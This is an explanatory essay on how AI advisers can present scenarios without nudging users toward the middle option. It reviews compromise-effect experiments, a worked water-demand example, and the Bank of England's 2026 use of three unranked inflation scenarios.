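# How AI advisers can present alternative futures without steering users to the middle option

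## Scenarios, forecasts, options and steering

Organisations such as health ministries training doctors and water companies sizing reservoirs must commit money now for conditions ten or thirty years away. They often plan from a short list of possible futures. Whoever draws up that list can influence the decision, even without arguing for any of the futures. People choosing among ordered alternatives tend to favour the middle one (the compromise effect), and their estimates tend to shift towards a figure they have just read (anchoring).

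Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now help draw up such lists. When someone asks a model for strategic or policy advice, the answer already fixes how many futures to consider, which ones, in what order and with what numbers. Anyone who builds or uses an AI adviser faces the difficulty of presenting alternative futures so that the reader's conclusion depends on the evidence rather than the layout.

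### Where AI already advises

In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet and of the boards of federal entities and government companies from January 2026, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025). In September 2026 the Cabinet also launched the Cabinet AI Advisor. Its thirty-two AI advisors assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject before ministers and make recommendations from an approved set of sources, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. The system will also connect new topics to past Cabinet decisions, according to The National's *Sheikh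 Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026).

According to the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026), the Cabinet's secretary-general had told a session at Davos that January that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human". This principle leaves the decision to a person but does not cover what that person is shown. The launch announcement does not specify how many alternatives a minister receives or how the system arranges them.

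Elsewhere, politicians use chatbots informally. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper in 2025 that he often asks ChatGPT and the French service LeChat for a second opinion (Min, 2025, *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*). He gave "should we think the complete opposite?" as one typical question, which asks for a contrasting option. His press secretary called the tools a sounding board. In Britain, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, according to records described by The Independent. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, points out that ministers' ability to consult a model as well as officials disrupts the usual ways officials manage what ministers read. Civil servants have long chosen which alternatives go into a briefing, but a chatbot makes that choice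 in seconds and no colleague has to review it first.

Specialists use AI to develop scenarios. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), written with the OECD, surveyed 167 experts in 55 countries whose job is to explore possible futures for governments, companies and other bodies. Two-thirds used AI in their work, and 63% of those users applied it to developing scenarios, or roughly two in five of everyone surveyed. The respondents came from three professional networks, so the figures are a poor guide to how often an ordinary ministry or firm uses AI this way.

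### Forecasts, scenarios and options

A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen. A scenario is a description of a possible future, not necessarily a likely one. An option is a course of action the decision-maker could take. Team PA's *Scenarios Overview*, a short guide to scenario work, similarly distinguishes between forecasts of what will happen, policy proposals for what should happen, and scenarios of what could happen.

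Scenarios and forecasts differ in how likely they are meant to be. The *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines a scenario as a plausible description of the future based on a coherent set of assumptions, and adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, from a forecasting textbook, explains that forecasters intend a forecast to be a likely outcome, whereas any one scenario may have a low probability. It also notes that sets of scenarios usually include a "best", a "middle" and a "worst" case. Readers may understandably mistake the middle case for the forecast. Expert usage can add to this confusion, since the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) notes that some studies apply the word "scenario" to best-guess projections.

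A planner can choose between options but not between scenarios. Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, combined existing definitions from the literature and found that scenarios refer to external forces, things that happen to the planner. For example, a drought is a scenario, while a new pipeline is an option. The UK Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) describes a procedure called policy stress-testing, in which planners ask how each option would fare in each scenario and change the options that hold up badly. An adviser who confuses the two, for example by saying "you could go for low, medium or high growth", invites the planner to choose something outside their control.

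The toolkit also warns that high, medium and low versions of a forecast cover a narrower range of possibilities than they seem to. Analysts produce them by changing an assumption, such as economic growth, while keeping the same model of how the system works. Scenarios in the fuller sense allow for changes in the system itself.

### A water utility asks about 2040

Water utilities, for example, present future demand in different ways. Seattle Public Utilities' *Long-Range Water Demand Forecast* gives a central projection, the single path a forecaster presents as the best guess, in which demand rises gradually to 137 million gallons a day by 2039. It also gives a probability, above 90%, that demand will stay within what existing sources can reliably supply through 2060. The City of Austin models high, medium and low demand for 2040, 2080 and later.

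A utility that plans for too little demand finishes its projects late or builds them too small, while one that plans for too much wastes money, overestimates its revenue and can end up with oversized works that harm water quality (Alliance for Water Efficiency, 2025). In California, overestimating demand has been the common mistake. Capone and Marston (2025), in *Water Demand Projection Accuracy and Demand Management Trends in California Cities*, compared the plans of 61 suppliers with actual demand between 2000 and 2020. The suppliers overestimated demand by an average of 25% five years ahead and 74% twenty years ahead, mainly because they expected use per head to hold steady or rise when it fell by 1.9% a year.

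A hypothetical water utility supplies 100 million litres a day in 2026 and wants to know how much growth in demand to plan for by 2040. There are four scenarios. The population grows by a fifth in all of them, and the rest of the change in demand depends on how people and industry use water. The adviser shows three of the four scenarios in its answer, and the group shown together is called a scenario set. Set L contains the three scenarios with the lowest growth, and set H contains the three with the highest.

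| Change in demand by 2040 | What happens | Million litres a day | Place in set L | Place in set H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | Use per head falls about 2% a year, close to the Californian rate | 90 | Low end | Absent |
| +5% | Use per head falls about 1% a year | 105 | Middle | Low end |
| +20% | Use per head stays flat | 120 | High end | Middle |
| +60% | Use per head stays flat and new industry takes 40 million litres a day | 160 | Absent | High end |

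The +5% scenario is in the middle of L and at one end of H, while the +20% scenario is at one end of L and in the middle of H. Nothing else about either scenario changes.

Suppose the planner asks in one line what growth in water demand to plan for by 2040. The adviser gives three cases to consider, a low one of −10%, a moderate one of +5% and a high one of +20%. It adds a sentence on how each might come about and suggests weighing them against the capital budget.

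The planner didn't ask for any of the reply's structure, though the reply looks like plain information. The adviser gave three futures when it could have given one or four. It left out +60%, the only scenario in which the utility gains a new kind of customer. It listed the cases in rising order, which put +5% in the middle, and gave each a single round figure with no range or probability. The planner had asked what to plan for, but the adviser listed what could happen and left the planner to work out what to plan for from that list.

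Labels can also steer users, because a word like "moderate" implies approval as well as describing a quantity. The Government Office for Science tells people who name scenarios not to give the pleasant name to the one they prefer. Its own project on reaching net zero emissions used names such as Slow Lane Society and Atomised Society, and had no "central" case. If the adviser had shown set H under the same three labels, +5% would have become the low case and +20% the moderate one, so "moderate" would have meant 15 million litres a day more without any new information about the town.

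### Two meanings of "the middle"

A planner who settles on the middle figure may believe that it describes the most likely future, or may choose it because it is the safest of the utility's options to defend. An official who builds for +5% after reading set L may expect +5%, or may have no view about 2040 and simply want a plan that neither the finance committee nor the engineers will attack.

The middle option need not correspond to the middle scenario. Suppose the utility can repair leaks and pay customers to install efficient fittings, build a modest treatment works with land beside it for an extension, or build a full-sized works at once. The modest works falls between the other two in cost. It may also be the best option, because the utility can enlarge it if industry arrives. That reason would still hold if either of the other options were removed, whereas a preference for the middle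 option would no longer support it.

A sensible planner may build for a future other than the one they think most likely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the probabilities of the four scenarios, from lowest to highest, are 15%, 45%, 30% and 10%, which makes +5% the most likely. Suppose also that each million litres a day of idle capacity costs the utility one unit, and each million litres a day of shortage costs three. Building for +5% then has an expected cost of about 32 units, and building for +20% about 23. The planner should therefore build for +20%, even though +5% is still the most likely future. If shortage and idle capacity cost the same, +5% would be the better plan under the same probabilities.

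*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a paper on how governments should use predictions about advanced AI, recommends treating forecasts as material for building scenarios and not as "point estimates to optimize around". It argues that governments plan in detail for a crisis over Taiwan, even if they think one unlikely, because the consequences of being unprepared would be serious. An adviser that reports only the most likely future, however accurately, can leave out a less likely one that should guide the decision.

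### What counts as steering

Steering is a change in a person's belief or choice caused by features of the presentation that carry no relevant information. It can be unintentional. A model that lists three cases because lists of three are common in its training data can steer users as effectively as a person who is trying to influence them.

A planner may settle on the middle scenario because the evidence supports it. Under the invented probabilities, +5% is both the most likely future and the middle scenario in set L, so a planner who reads set L and names +5% as most likely is right. A planner who is following the evidence would also name +5% after reading set H. One who would switch to +20% is following the list, and their +5% answer was correct only by luck. Because a single answer can't distinguish these two planners, detecting steering requires comparing answers to two arrangements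 of the same information.

L and H do not contain exactly the same information. A planner who sees +60% learns that the adviser thinks such growth worth mentioning, and someone who knows little about the town may reasonably raise an estimate as a result. A cleaner comparison gives both planners one background sheet with all four scenarios and everything known about their likelihood, and varies only which three the adviser then discusses. Any gap that remains between the planners' estimates is steering. Without the sheet, part of the gap may be fair inference, and how fair depends on how the adviser chose the scenarios. The planner was right to raise the estimate if the adviser included +60% because a chip factory has applied for a permit, but not if the adviser only wanted a third scenario for the list.

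The definition of steering applies even if no layout is neutral, as a sceptic may argue because every answer has some order and length. When two planners with identical facts reach different conclusions because their lists were laid out differently, the layout has influenced at least one of them, even if nobody can tell which.

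## Why people favour the middle option

The compromise effect, people's tendency to favour the middle option, concerns choices between courses of action. It therefore applies to the water utility's four scenarios only if each is treated as a plan to build enough capacity for that scenario's demand. The more demand a plan covers, the more it costs and the better it protects against shortage.

Suppose 200 planners read the same background sheet about all four plans. Half then get an answer that discusses the three plans in set L, and the other half get one that discusses the three in set H. Each planner picks one of the three plans discussed in their answer, with these invented results.

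| Build for | Share of choices from set L | Share of choices from set H |
|---|---|---|
| −10% | 20% | Not discussed |
| +5% | 50% | 30% |
| +20% | 30% | 50% |
| +60% | Not discussed | 20% |

Trueblood, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, define the effect formally. Take two options, X and Y, and two extreme ones. Adding C_X to the list puts X in the middle, and adding C_Y puts Y there. A compromise effect occurs when

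P(X | {X, Y, C_X}) > P(X | {X, Y, C_Y})

and when the matching inequality holds for Y. P(X | S) stands for the probability that a person picks X from the list S. In the example X is the +5% plan, Y is the +20% plan, and the plans for −10% and +60% are C_X and C_Y. X wins 50% of choices from L but only 30% from H, and Y does the reverse.

### Relative and absolute share

The invented planners also violate an assumption of many models of choice, independence of irrelevant alternatives, which holds that adding an option does not change the ratio between the shares of two existing options. If +5% beats +20% by five to three when −10% is on the list, it should still do so when +60% replaces −10%, but in the table the ratio is reversed.

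A changed ratio does not prove that anyone was inconsistent. For an individual, the condition means that someone who prefers the +5% plan to the +20% plan keeps that preference whatever else is on offer. Pinger, Ruhmer-Krell and Schumacher (2016), in *The Compromise Effect in Action*, point out that group totals cannot show whether anyone has violated it. Suppose 100 planners see only +5% and +20% and split evenly, and the adviser then adds +60%. Planners who had always wanted more capacity now choose the new plan, and most of them will come from +20%, which had been the closest option. If fifteen switch from +20% and five from +5%, the shares become 45% for +5%, 35% for +20% and 20% for +60%, so the ratio between the original plans changes even though nobody's preferences did.

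If people choose consistently, adding an extreme option should draw more of them from the option next to it than from the one at the far end. Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, call this the betweenness inequality and derive it, under plausible conditions, from the assumption that each person picks the option they value most. In the compromise effect, the far option loses more. In set H, 20% choose the +60% plan, but the plan next to it still has 50% and the +5% plan has dropped to 30%.

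Researchers measure this in two ways, which can give different answers. Relative share counts only the people who pick one of the two original options. For +20%, it rises from 50% in the pair to 50/(50 + 30), or 62.5%, in set H. Absolute share counts everyone, and by that measure +20% stays at 50%. A rise in absolute share is more striking, because adding options can never increase an existing option's share if everyone picks what they value most. It is also harder to produce, because some people choose the new option. For an adviser, a rise in relative share is already a problem if the user is really deciding between the two original plans.

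### Experiments with shoppers

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, asked 372 marketing students to choose between hypothetical products, each described by two attributes. Different students saw different lists. Students chose a $299 television 23% of the time when it was at one end of the range, and 48% of the time when a $146 model put it in the middle. Across eleven such comparisons, covering flats, calculators, batteries, mouthwash and televisions, being in the middle raised a product's share of choices by an average of 17.5 percentage points, and nine of the eleven gains were statistically significant.

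In one test, students chose between a battery that lasted 12 hours and one that lasted 14 hours but was more likely to corrode. Some lists also included a third battery marked as unavailable. Students chose the 14-hour battery 34% of the time when the unavailable battery lasted 10 hours and 60% of the time when it lasted 16 hours, even though they could choose from the same two batteries in both cases. An adviser that mentions a plan only to rule it out may similarly shift the choice among the remaining plans.

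Simonson and Tversky used more realistic products, with pictures and prices from a shop's catalogue. They ran 22 experiments, most of them with students at three American universities. In one, 106 people chose between two Minolta cameras at $169.99 and $239.99 and split evenly. Another 115 people could also choose a $469.99 model, and 22% chose the cheapest camera, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. The middle camera's share of all choices rose from 50% to 57%, but its share among people who chose one of the two cheaper cameras rose from 50% to 72%. The effect looks about three times as large if only the second increase is reported as it does if only the first is.

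Adding a middle option can draw people away from the cheapest option much more than from the most expensive one. When Simonson and Tversky offered a $39.99 cassette player against one at $149.99, people split 51% to 49%. Adding a $64.99 player cut the cheapest player's share to 9% and left the most expensive with 43%. They call this pattern polarisation, because people avoided the lowest quality but did not much mind the highest price. They speculate that quality is the goal of a purchase and price only the means. A utility's goal is reliable supply. If they are right, adding a medium-sized treatment works between a cheap plan and an expensive one would mainly reduce support for the cheap plan, and a three-item list could raise spending even among planners who never pick the middle.

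Three later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, found that relative shares change. Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt (2011), in *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect*, combined 83 comparisons from 13 studies. After adjusting for differences in design, they found that an option gained both relative and absolute share on average when it became the middle one. The same group's larger study, *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016), with 142 observations, again found that people chose middle options significantly more often than others. Cai and Pleskac (2023), in *Where are the context effects?*, pooled 23 papers with 29,538 observations on the compromise effect and two related effects. They found a robust change in relative shares but only a weak compromise effect on absolute shares.

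So the disagreement is about absolute share, and part of it may come from the mix of experiments in each pool. Neumann and colleagues found that absolute gains were more likely when researchers compared two lists of three, as with L and H, than when they added a third option to a pair. A pool with more experiments that add an option to a pair would therefore show a weaker absolute effect, even if people behaved identically. *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* reports that researchers can also reach contradictory conclusions about which conditions strengthen the effect, depending on whether they measure absolute gains, relative gains or the proportion of people choosing the middle.

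With that warning, the 2016 analysis gives some idea of when the effect is strong. Its size varied between designs by up to three times the average. It was more likely when options differed on many attributes, when those attributes were described in words rather than numbers, when the product was practical rather than enjoyable, and when the added option extended the list at the high-quality end. Trade-offs between price and quality weakened it. Strategic advice has some features that favour the effect and others that weaken it. For example, a briefing on water supply compares plans on many attributes, mostly in prose and for a practical purpose, but it usually centres on a trade-off between cost and performance.

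Other conditions seem likely to strengthen the preference for the middle option in public decisions. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (Rosendo-Rios and Shukla, 2026) lists earlier findings that this preference grows when people have little information, are not rushed, cannot decline to choose, or are deciding for somebody else. A planner who must recommend something to a council by the end of the quarter, on behalf of a whole town, meets at least three of these conditions. The paper's own four experiments, with 1,063 participants, were about subscriptions to AI chatbots. A single ad-funded tier between the free and paid versions drew people from both. With two such tiers, free users still moved up, but paying subscribers largely stayed where they were.

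Applying a figure from these studies directly to ministers would be a mistake. Nearly all the experiments arrange the options' attributes in one way, as Cai and Pleskac point out, and the leading models of choice make very different predictions for other arrangements. However, Neumann and colleagues found no significant difference between undergraduates and other participants, so the common objection that psychologists study only students is weaker here than usual.

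### Why the middle attracts people

Simonson and Tversky explain the effect through loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. They suggest that people compare each option with the others on the list and treat its disadvantages as losses, which favours the middle option. For example, a list might offer a small, a medium and a large treatment works, each one step more expensive and one step safer than the last. Compared with each other plan on the list, a plan gains one point for each step of advantage and loses two for each step of disadvantage. If the list has only two neighbouring plans, both score −1 and tie. With all three on the list, the small works scores −1 against the medium and −2 against the large, a total of −3, and the large works also gets −3. The medium works scores −2 and wins because it is never more than one step behind on cost or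 safety.

The same arithmetic can produce polarisation. If people give double weight to disadvantages in safety but not in cost, the scores from small to large become −3, −1 and 0, and the cheapest plan scores lowest. If this account is right, the effect should persist when people choose in private and already know everything about the options, and disappear when the attributes are neither good nor bad.

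Trueblood and colleagues tested that last prediction by showing students three rectangles at a time and asking which had the largest area. On the key trials, all three had the same area, and one was intermediate in height and width. Choosing a narrow rectangle involves no loss, yet students picked a rectangle on 42% of trials when it was the intermediate one and 40% when it was not. Of the 59 students whose data were analysed, 66% showed this pattern. The researchers conclude that loss aversion cannot be the general explanation. This seems right, but the difference is tiny and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054). Loss aversion could still account for much of the far larger gap in choices between products.

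People may also favour the middle option because they expect others to judge their choice. Simonson proposed that people who are unsure what they want pick the option with the best reasons behind it, and that a compromise is safe when they don't know their audience's tastes. If so, an audience should strengthen the effect. It did in a pilot study with 147 students. In the main study, where some students expected the class to evaluate their choices by name, the audience added only 2.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Simonson points out that the warning about an audience worked less well at two of the three universities. At the third, the audience significantly strengthened the effect.

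A choice can be easy to justify because it draws little criticism or because it is easy to defend, and another of Simonson's studies separates the two. A hundred students predicted how a class would react to particular choices. They expected less criticism of a middle option, but they did not expect it to be easier to defend. Asked about habits, 65 of them said they would sooner criticise a person who tends to avoid middle options, and 35 a person who tends to choose them. Some of the 35 described the habit as "wishy washy" or "settling for mediocrity". The middle option seems to protect people from criticism more than it gives them an argument. This would also fit a finding by Simonson and Nowlis, reported by Pinger and colleagues, that the effect gets weaker when people have to state their reasons. A planner who must write down reasons for choosing the medium works, without mentioning the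 other two options, may find few.

People can also favour the middle option because of what they infer from the list. A shopper who does not know how good a camera an ordinary person needs can assume that the shop stocks its range for ordinary people, and buy something near the centre. Zettelmeyer, Prelec and Wernerfelt (1997), in *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, measured how much of the list's effect on choices such reasoning could explain. They ran a standard experiment on this effect, and also asked participants where the available products stood in the wider market, on a line from cheap and basic to expensive and good. From those answers they calculated how far choices should shift if inference were the only cause. For their products, inference accounted for two-thirds of the average effect and about half of the variation between product categories.

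Inference does not fully explain why people favour the middle option. Simonson and Tversky repeated the camera experiment after participants had looked through five cameras, including all three on the longer list. Everyone knew that the $469.99 model existed, whichever list they received, but the middle camera still did better on the longer list. The unavailable batteries are weaker evidence of this, because students can still infer a normal battery life from a battery that is out of stock.

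If inference does account for about two-thirds of the response, much of what looks like bias is fairly sensible. As with the +60% scenario, how sensible it is depends on why the adviser chose the options it listed. A shop's range is informative because a shop that stocks the wrong cameras loses money. A chatbot may have no comparable reason for the three plans it lists. In that case, the planner's reasoning goes wrong only because the adviser didn't explain how it chose them.

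The remedy therefore depends on the cause. The obvious way to correct a mistaken inference is to say how the adviser made the list. If it says "these plans span what is technically possible, and the middle one is not a recommendation", the planner should stop reading anything into the middle. If it says "these are the sizes that comparable utilities have built", the planner has good reason to give the middle some weight, and hiding or scrambling the list would throw away useful information. Disclosure should do much less against loss aversion, because knowing how the adviser chose the plans doesn't make a plan's drawbacks look any smaller beside the others. Simonson and Tversky suspect that the effect fades when people judge each option separately and on its absolute merits. That suggests assessing each plan against a fixed standard, such as its total cost and the chance of a shortage by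 2040, before comparing the plans. Neither step removes the motive of a planner who mostly wants protection from criticism. Requiring the planner to give a reason that would still hold if the list changed would help more.

### Outside the laboratory and the shop

These results may not carry over to real decisions. *The Limits of Attraction* examines the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse version of an option makes that option more popular. It found only five studies that reported the effect with anything other than highly stylised choices. Someone buying a television, for example, looks at pictures on screens rather than comparing a quality score of 7.3 at $390 with a score of 8.8 at $610. The compromise effect may hold up better, because it appears to be stronger for attributes described in words. A chatbot's answer is also rather stylised, so a planner who reads three bullet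 points, each with a cost and a capacity, is closer to Simonson's students than to a shopper looking at screens.

The best test with real money comes from a restaurant in north-eastern Germany. Pinger and colleagues obtained 21 successive menus and the restaurant's bills from January 2002 to May 2009, which recorded 88,113 choices of main dish. Each menu listed between 24 and 30 dishes in six categories, from cheapest to most expensive. The researchers found nine occasions when the restaurant added exactly one dish at the top or bottom of a category and changed nothing else in that category. The dish that had previously been at that end gained about five percentage points of its category's sales on average, although the effect ranged from nothing in some categories to more than a doubling in others.

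Five points is far less than Simonson's 17.5, but the two figures measure different things. The restaurant added dishes to an existing list, so the gain is in absolute share despite an extra competitor, which should never happen if people have stable preferences. Diners also had plenty of other dishes to choose from, many of them familiar. These conditions make the result more impressive than its size suggests. Its main weakness is that it doesn't show which explanation is correct, since diners may infer something about what the restaurant does well from a new and expensive steak.

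The effect was also stronger for people who dined in groups, and it was not statistically significant for people who ate alone. Only about 7% of bills listed a single main dish, so a modest effect among lone diners could have gone unnoticed. Still, the difference fits the idea that people choose the middle option partly because others will see their choice. Planners are closer to the group diners in this respect, because other people nearly always see strategic decisions, including the committees that approve the plans and the auditors who read them later.

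Professionals may favour the middle option too. Simonson and Tversky repeated several of their problems with business executives and found similar patterns. *Context-Dependence in Legal Decision Making* (Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky, 1996) reports five experiments on legal choices, in which people rated the same option more favourably when it was intermediate than when it was extreme. *Forty years of context effect research in marketing* (Adler, Schöniger and colleagues, 2023) also cites work on elections and on doctors' choice of medication, though not all of it concerns the compromise effect. The legal experiments are the closest to strategic advice, because a legal decision affects someone other than the person who makes it and no market price settles which answer was best. They are much better evidence for the direction of the effect in policy work than for its size.

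Real cases are harder to interpret. *Latitude and Severity of Sentencing Options, Race of the Victim* discusses a murder trial in which the judge refused to let the jury consider second-degree murder or manslaughter. The jury acquitted, and many lawyers blamed the missing middle verdicts. But both the prosecution and the defence had objected to the judge's decision, so evidently they did not agree beforehand on whom the shorter list would help. One trial cannot show what the same jurors would have decided with the full list.

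In *Salience Theory of Judicial Decisions*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013) offer another explanation of why the list of options matters in court. They argue that judges, like everyone else, give too much weight to the feature that differs most, proportionally, from the average of the alternatives in view. An extra $10 for a better bottle of wine stands out when the choices cost $10 and $20, but is barely noticeable when they cost $50 and $60. The way an adviser states costs to a utility could therefore matter as much as which plans it lists. A difference of 10 million looks large between plans that cost 20 and 30 million. If the adviser adds the same 200 million of existing spending to both, the difference looks negligible, and the planner focuses on capacity instead.

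Most of these experiments concern what people want, but the students judging rectangles were answering a question of fact, which shape was largest. Trueblood and colleagues compare their result with those of earlier experiments. In Simonson's product choices, people chose the middle option 50% of the time and its rival 34%. In a separate task built on inference problems, the split was 48% to 38%. They suggest that the effect may be small for rectangles because people answer quickly, and cite a finding that it grows as people take longer to deliberate. It may therefore be larger in strategic decisions, which people make slowly. A planner who reads three scenarios and asks which will come true is also trying to work out a fact, and given the results from the inference problems, the middle position seems able to influence that judgement too.

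## How a middle scenario comes to be read as the forecast

Presenting three scenarios can change what people believe will happen, as well as which plan they choose. When Schnaars and Topol (1987) gave forecasters an optimistic, a middle and a pessimistic scenario, the forecasters became more confident but no more accurate. This is a problem for anyone who offers several scenarios to make people less sure about the future. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal warn in *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental* that such scenarios can worsen demand forecasts and production decisions.

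Neither result shows that people adopt the middle scenario as their forecast. Readers given a good, a bad and a middle case may treat the outer two as limits and the middle one as the answer, and so feel more confident. But a convincing story about any of the three could also raise their confidence. A recent episode at the Bank of England shows more of the process, because the people who used the scenarios published their reasons.

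### Three scenarios and no forecast

The Bank of England sets Britain's main interest rate to keep inflation at 2%. It publishes economic projections every quarter, normally including a central projection. In April 2026, two months after war broke out in Iran, its *Monetary Policy Report* instead contained three scenarios, "without any one being designated as a central projection".

The only recent precedent was in May 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, when the Bank replaced its central projection with a single illustrative scenario, according to *Central reservations*, a speech by committee member Alan Taylor (2026). Taylor points out that this scenario was still obviously central, because it was the only one and reflected the committee's best guess. In April 2026, the Bank did not build any of the three paths as a best guess.

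The scenarios differed mainly in the price of oil and gas and in the strength of second-round effects, the further rises in wages and prices that follow when workers and firms react to higher inflation. The Bank usually assumes that energy prices will follow the futures curve, the prices at which traders now agree to buy and sell for later delivery.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
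| Oil and gas prices | Follow the futures curve | Same peak as in A, slower fall | Rise sharply and stay high |
| Second-round effects | None | Modest | Strong |
| Peak inflation | 3.6% | 3.7% | 6.2% |
| Inflation, second quarter of 2027 | 2.9% | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| Inflation, second quarter of 2028 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Inflation, second quarter of 2029 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

B comes second in order but is far from the midpoint between A and C. For the second quarter of 2027, that midpoint is 4.25% and B is more than a percentage point lower, so anyone who took B as an even balance between a mild outcome and a severe one was wrong about the numbers.

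B may also have looked like a forecast because inflation settles on the Bank's 2% target in B, while it falls below the target in A and stays above it in C. Taylor says that in earlier years the Bank sometimes used judgement to adjust its central projection when projected inflation two to three years ahead was too far from the target. Regular readers would therefore have seen many central projections that ended roughly where B did.

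### How the committee, the press and investors used B

The committee voted 8–1 to keep Bank Rate at 3.75%, and each member wrote a paragraph of explanation for the minutes in the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, April 2026* (2026). Three of the nine members favoured scenario B. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, and Sarah Breeden put most weight on it, and Clare Lombardelli put more weight on it than on scenario A.

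Of the other six, Dave Ramsden weighted A and B equally, and Swati Dhingra thought all three were still in play. Megan Greene thought inflation might end up between B and C. Taylor leaned towards an outcome between A and a path built on the Bank's standard assumptions. Catherine Mann expected stronger second-round effects than the Bank had assumed in the scenarios, and Huw Pill, who voted to raise the rate, thought the risk of such effects was skewed upwards in all three. B therefore had more support than A or C, but no majority.

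B played a larger part in the governor's public argument than in the minutes. In the opening remarks of *Monetary Policy Press Conference*, Bailey (2026) argued for holding rates by "drawing on the evidence from Scenario B". Bailey then described C as a risk that could lead to higher rates, and A as the result of a prompt end to the war. Central banks normally use a central projection this way, justifying today's decision with it and treating other outcomes as departures from it.

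The Bank of England named its scenarios only A, B and C, but journalists added descriptions. Reuters (2026) headed its summary of A "least inflationary", and Khaleej Times' *Bank of England holds rates, warns of inflation threat from Iran war* called C the most damaging. Both labels are accurate, but they rank the scenarios and put B in the middle. Morningstar's *Outlook for BoE rates uncertain after "active" hold* described the scenarios and then reported that Bailey and Breeden put most weight on B. Three weeks later, Dhingra said policy already looked tight enough to avoid a rate rise if B happened. investingLive's *A slew of BOE officials are speaking including BOE head Bailey* (2026) included a summary of Scenario B as background.

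Investors only slightly reduced the number of rate rises they were betting on by the end of the year, from 3 to 2.6, according to Peel Hunt's *Bank of England scenarios from the April Monetary Policy Report* (2026), an investment bank's note published the day after the scenarios. They were responding to the whole meeting, so the change is weak evidence of how they read B. In mid-June Ramsden was still explaining votes by the weights on A, B and C, according to Bruce (2026), a Reuters report. The letters had become a shared vocabulary and B a common reference point, but this doesn't show that people mistook B for the forecast.

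Two surveys of professional investors give a better test, because the Bank ran one before it published the scenarios and one after. The first was open from 15 to 17 April and had 77 respondents, and the second was open from 3 to 5 June and had 88 (Bank of England, *Market Participants Survey results*, April and June 2026).

| | April survey | June survey |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely Bank Rate in December 2026 (median) | 3.75% | 3.75% |
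| Chance of a rate below 3.75% in December 2026 (mean) | 31.5% | 9.3% |
| Chance of a rate of 4% or more in December 2026 (mean) | 32.6% | 52.5% |
| Expected inflation one year ahead (median) | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Expected inflation two years ahead (median) | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Expected inflation three years ahead (median) | 2.0% | 2.0% |

In June the Bank also asked investors what Bank Rate they would expect at the end of 2026 if they knew that A, B or C would happen. The median answers were 3.75% for A, 4% for B and 4.5% for C. The rate investors themselves thought most likely was 3.75%, which matches A and had not changed since April. If they had adopted B as their forecast, it should have been 4%.

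Investors' probabilities, however, moved in the direction B would have pulled them. Between the surveys, investors became much less inclined to expect a cut and more inclined to expect 4% or above. But oil prices had also risen by more than 20% in the eight days before the Bank published the scenarios, and investors had since read what each committee member thought, so the surveys can't show which of these caused the shift.

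In April, two weeks before the Bank published B, the median investor already expected inflation of 2.0% three years ahead, most likely because 2% is the Bank's target. The median answer was the same in June and matched the figure in B, so someone who looked only at the June answers could easily overstate the middle scenario's influence.

### How two uncertainties became one line

A table in Taylor's June speech shows where B's middle position came from. Energy prices become more severe down the rows, and second-round effects become stronger across the columns. Besides A, B and C, the table includes scenarios T and M. T, for "traditional", combines the futures curve with the Bank's usual judgement about second-round effects. M, which Greene had presented in an earlier speech, combines B's energy prices with stronger second-round effects.

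| Energy prices | No second-round effects | Usual judgement about second-round effects | Stronger second-round effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures curve | A | T | |
| More persistent shock | | B | M |
| Adverse shock | | | C |

Energy prices and second-round effects can be combined in nine ways, and the Bank published the three combinations on the diagonal. Both get worse from A to B to C, so the scenarios run from mild to severe. Other combinations are harder to rank. For example, to rank cheap energy with strong second-round effects against expensive energy with none, readers would first have to work out which factor matters more for inflation. By publishing only the diagonal, the Bank avoided this problem.

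Taylor notes a drawback of this order. When energy prices and second-round effects rise together, a reader can't tell how much of the extra inflation comes from each. No scenario matches the view of a reader who expects energy prices to fall but wages to respond strongly. The step from A to B is even harder to interpret because the Bank also changed a third assumption. In A, households cut their spending by more than usual.

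B is at the centre of the whole table as well as the diagonal, but its position in the table depends on the rows the Bank chose. The top row uses the Bank's usual energy assumption, the futures curve, and the other two rows use higher prices. If the Bank had also included a row with prices below the futures curve, T would have been at the centre and B would have been towards the severe end.

T lies between A and B, so a reader who took B as the Bank's conventional baseline was slightly wrong. If T stays between A and B throughout, the reader's error in expected inflation is at most 0.3 percentage points for the second quarter of 2027 and 0.5 points a year later. Even an error this small could turn an expected rate cut into an expected rise. Taylor argued that Bank Rate could start falling again in T, while the median investor expected it to rise to 4% in B. Some of that contrast reflects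 Taylor's own preference for lower rates, since the same investors expected no change even in A.

Taylor also gives the best defence of the diagonal, suggesting that it "may not be a choice but an inevitability". If a large energy shock sets off second-round effects, then severe energy prices are unlikely to occur without a wage response, and a single line from mild to severe is a fair summary. The Bank made a similar judgement in its April report. Taylor adds that the paths on and off the diagonal barely differ in the first year and separate in the second and third.

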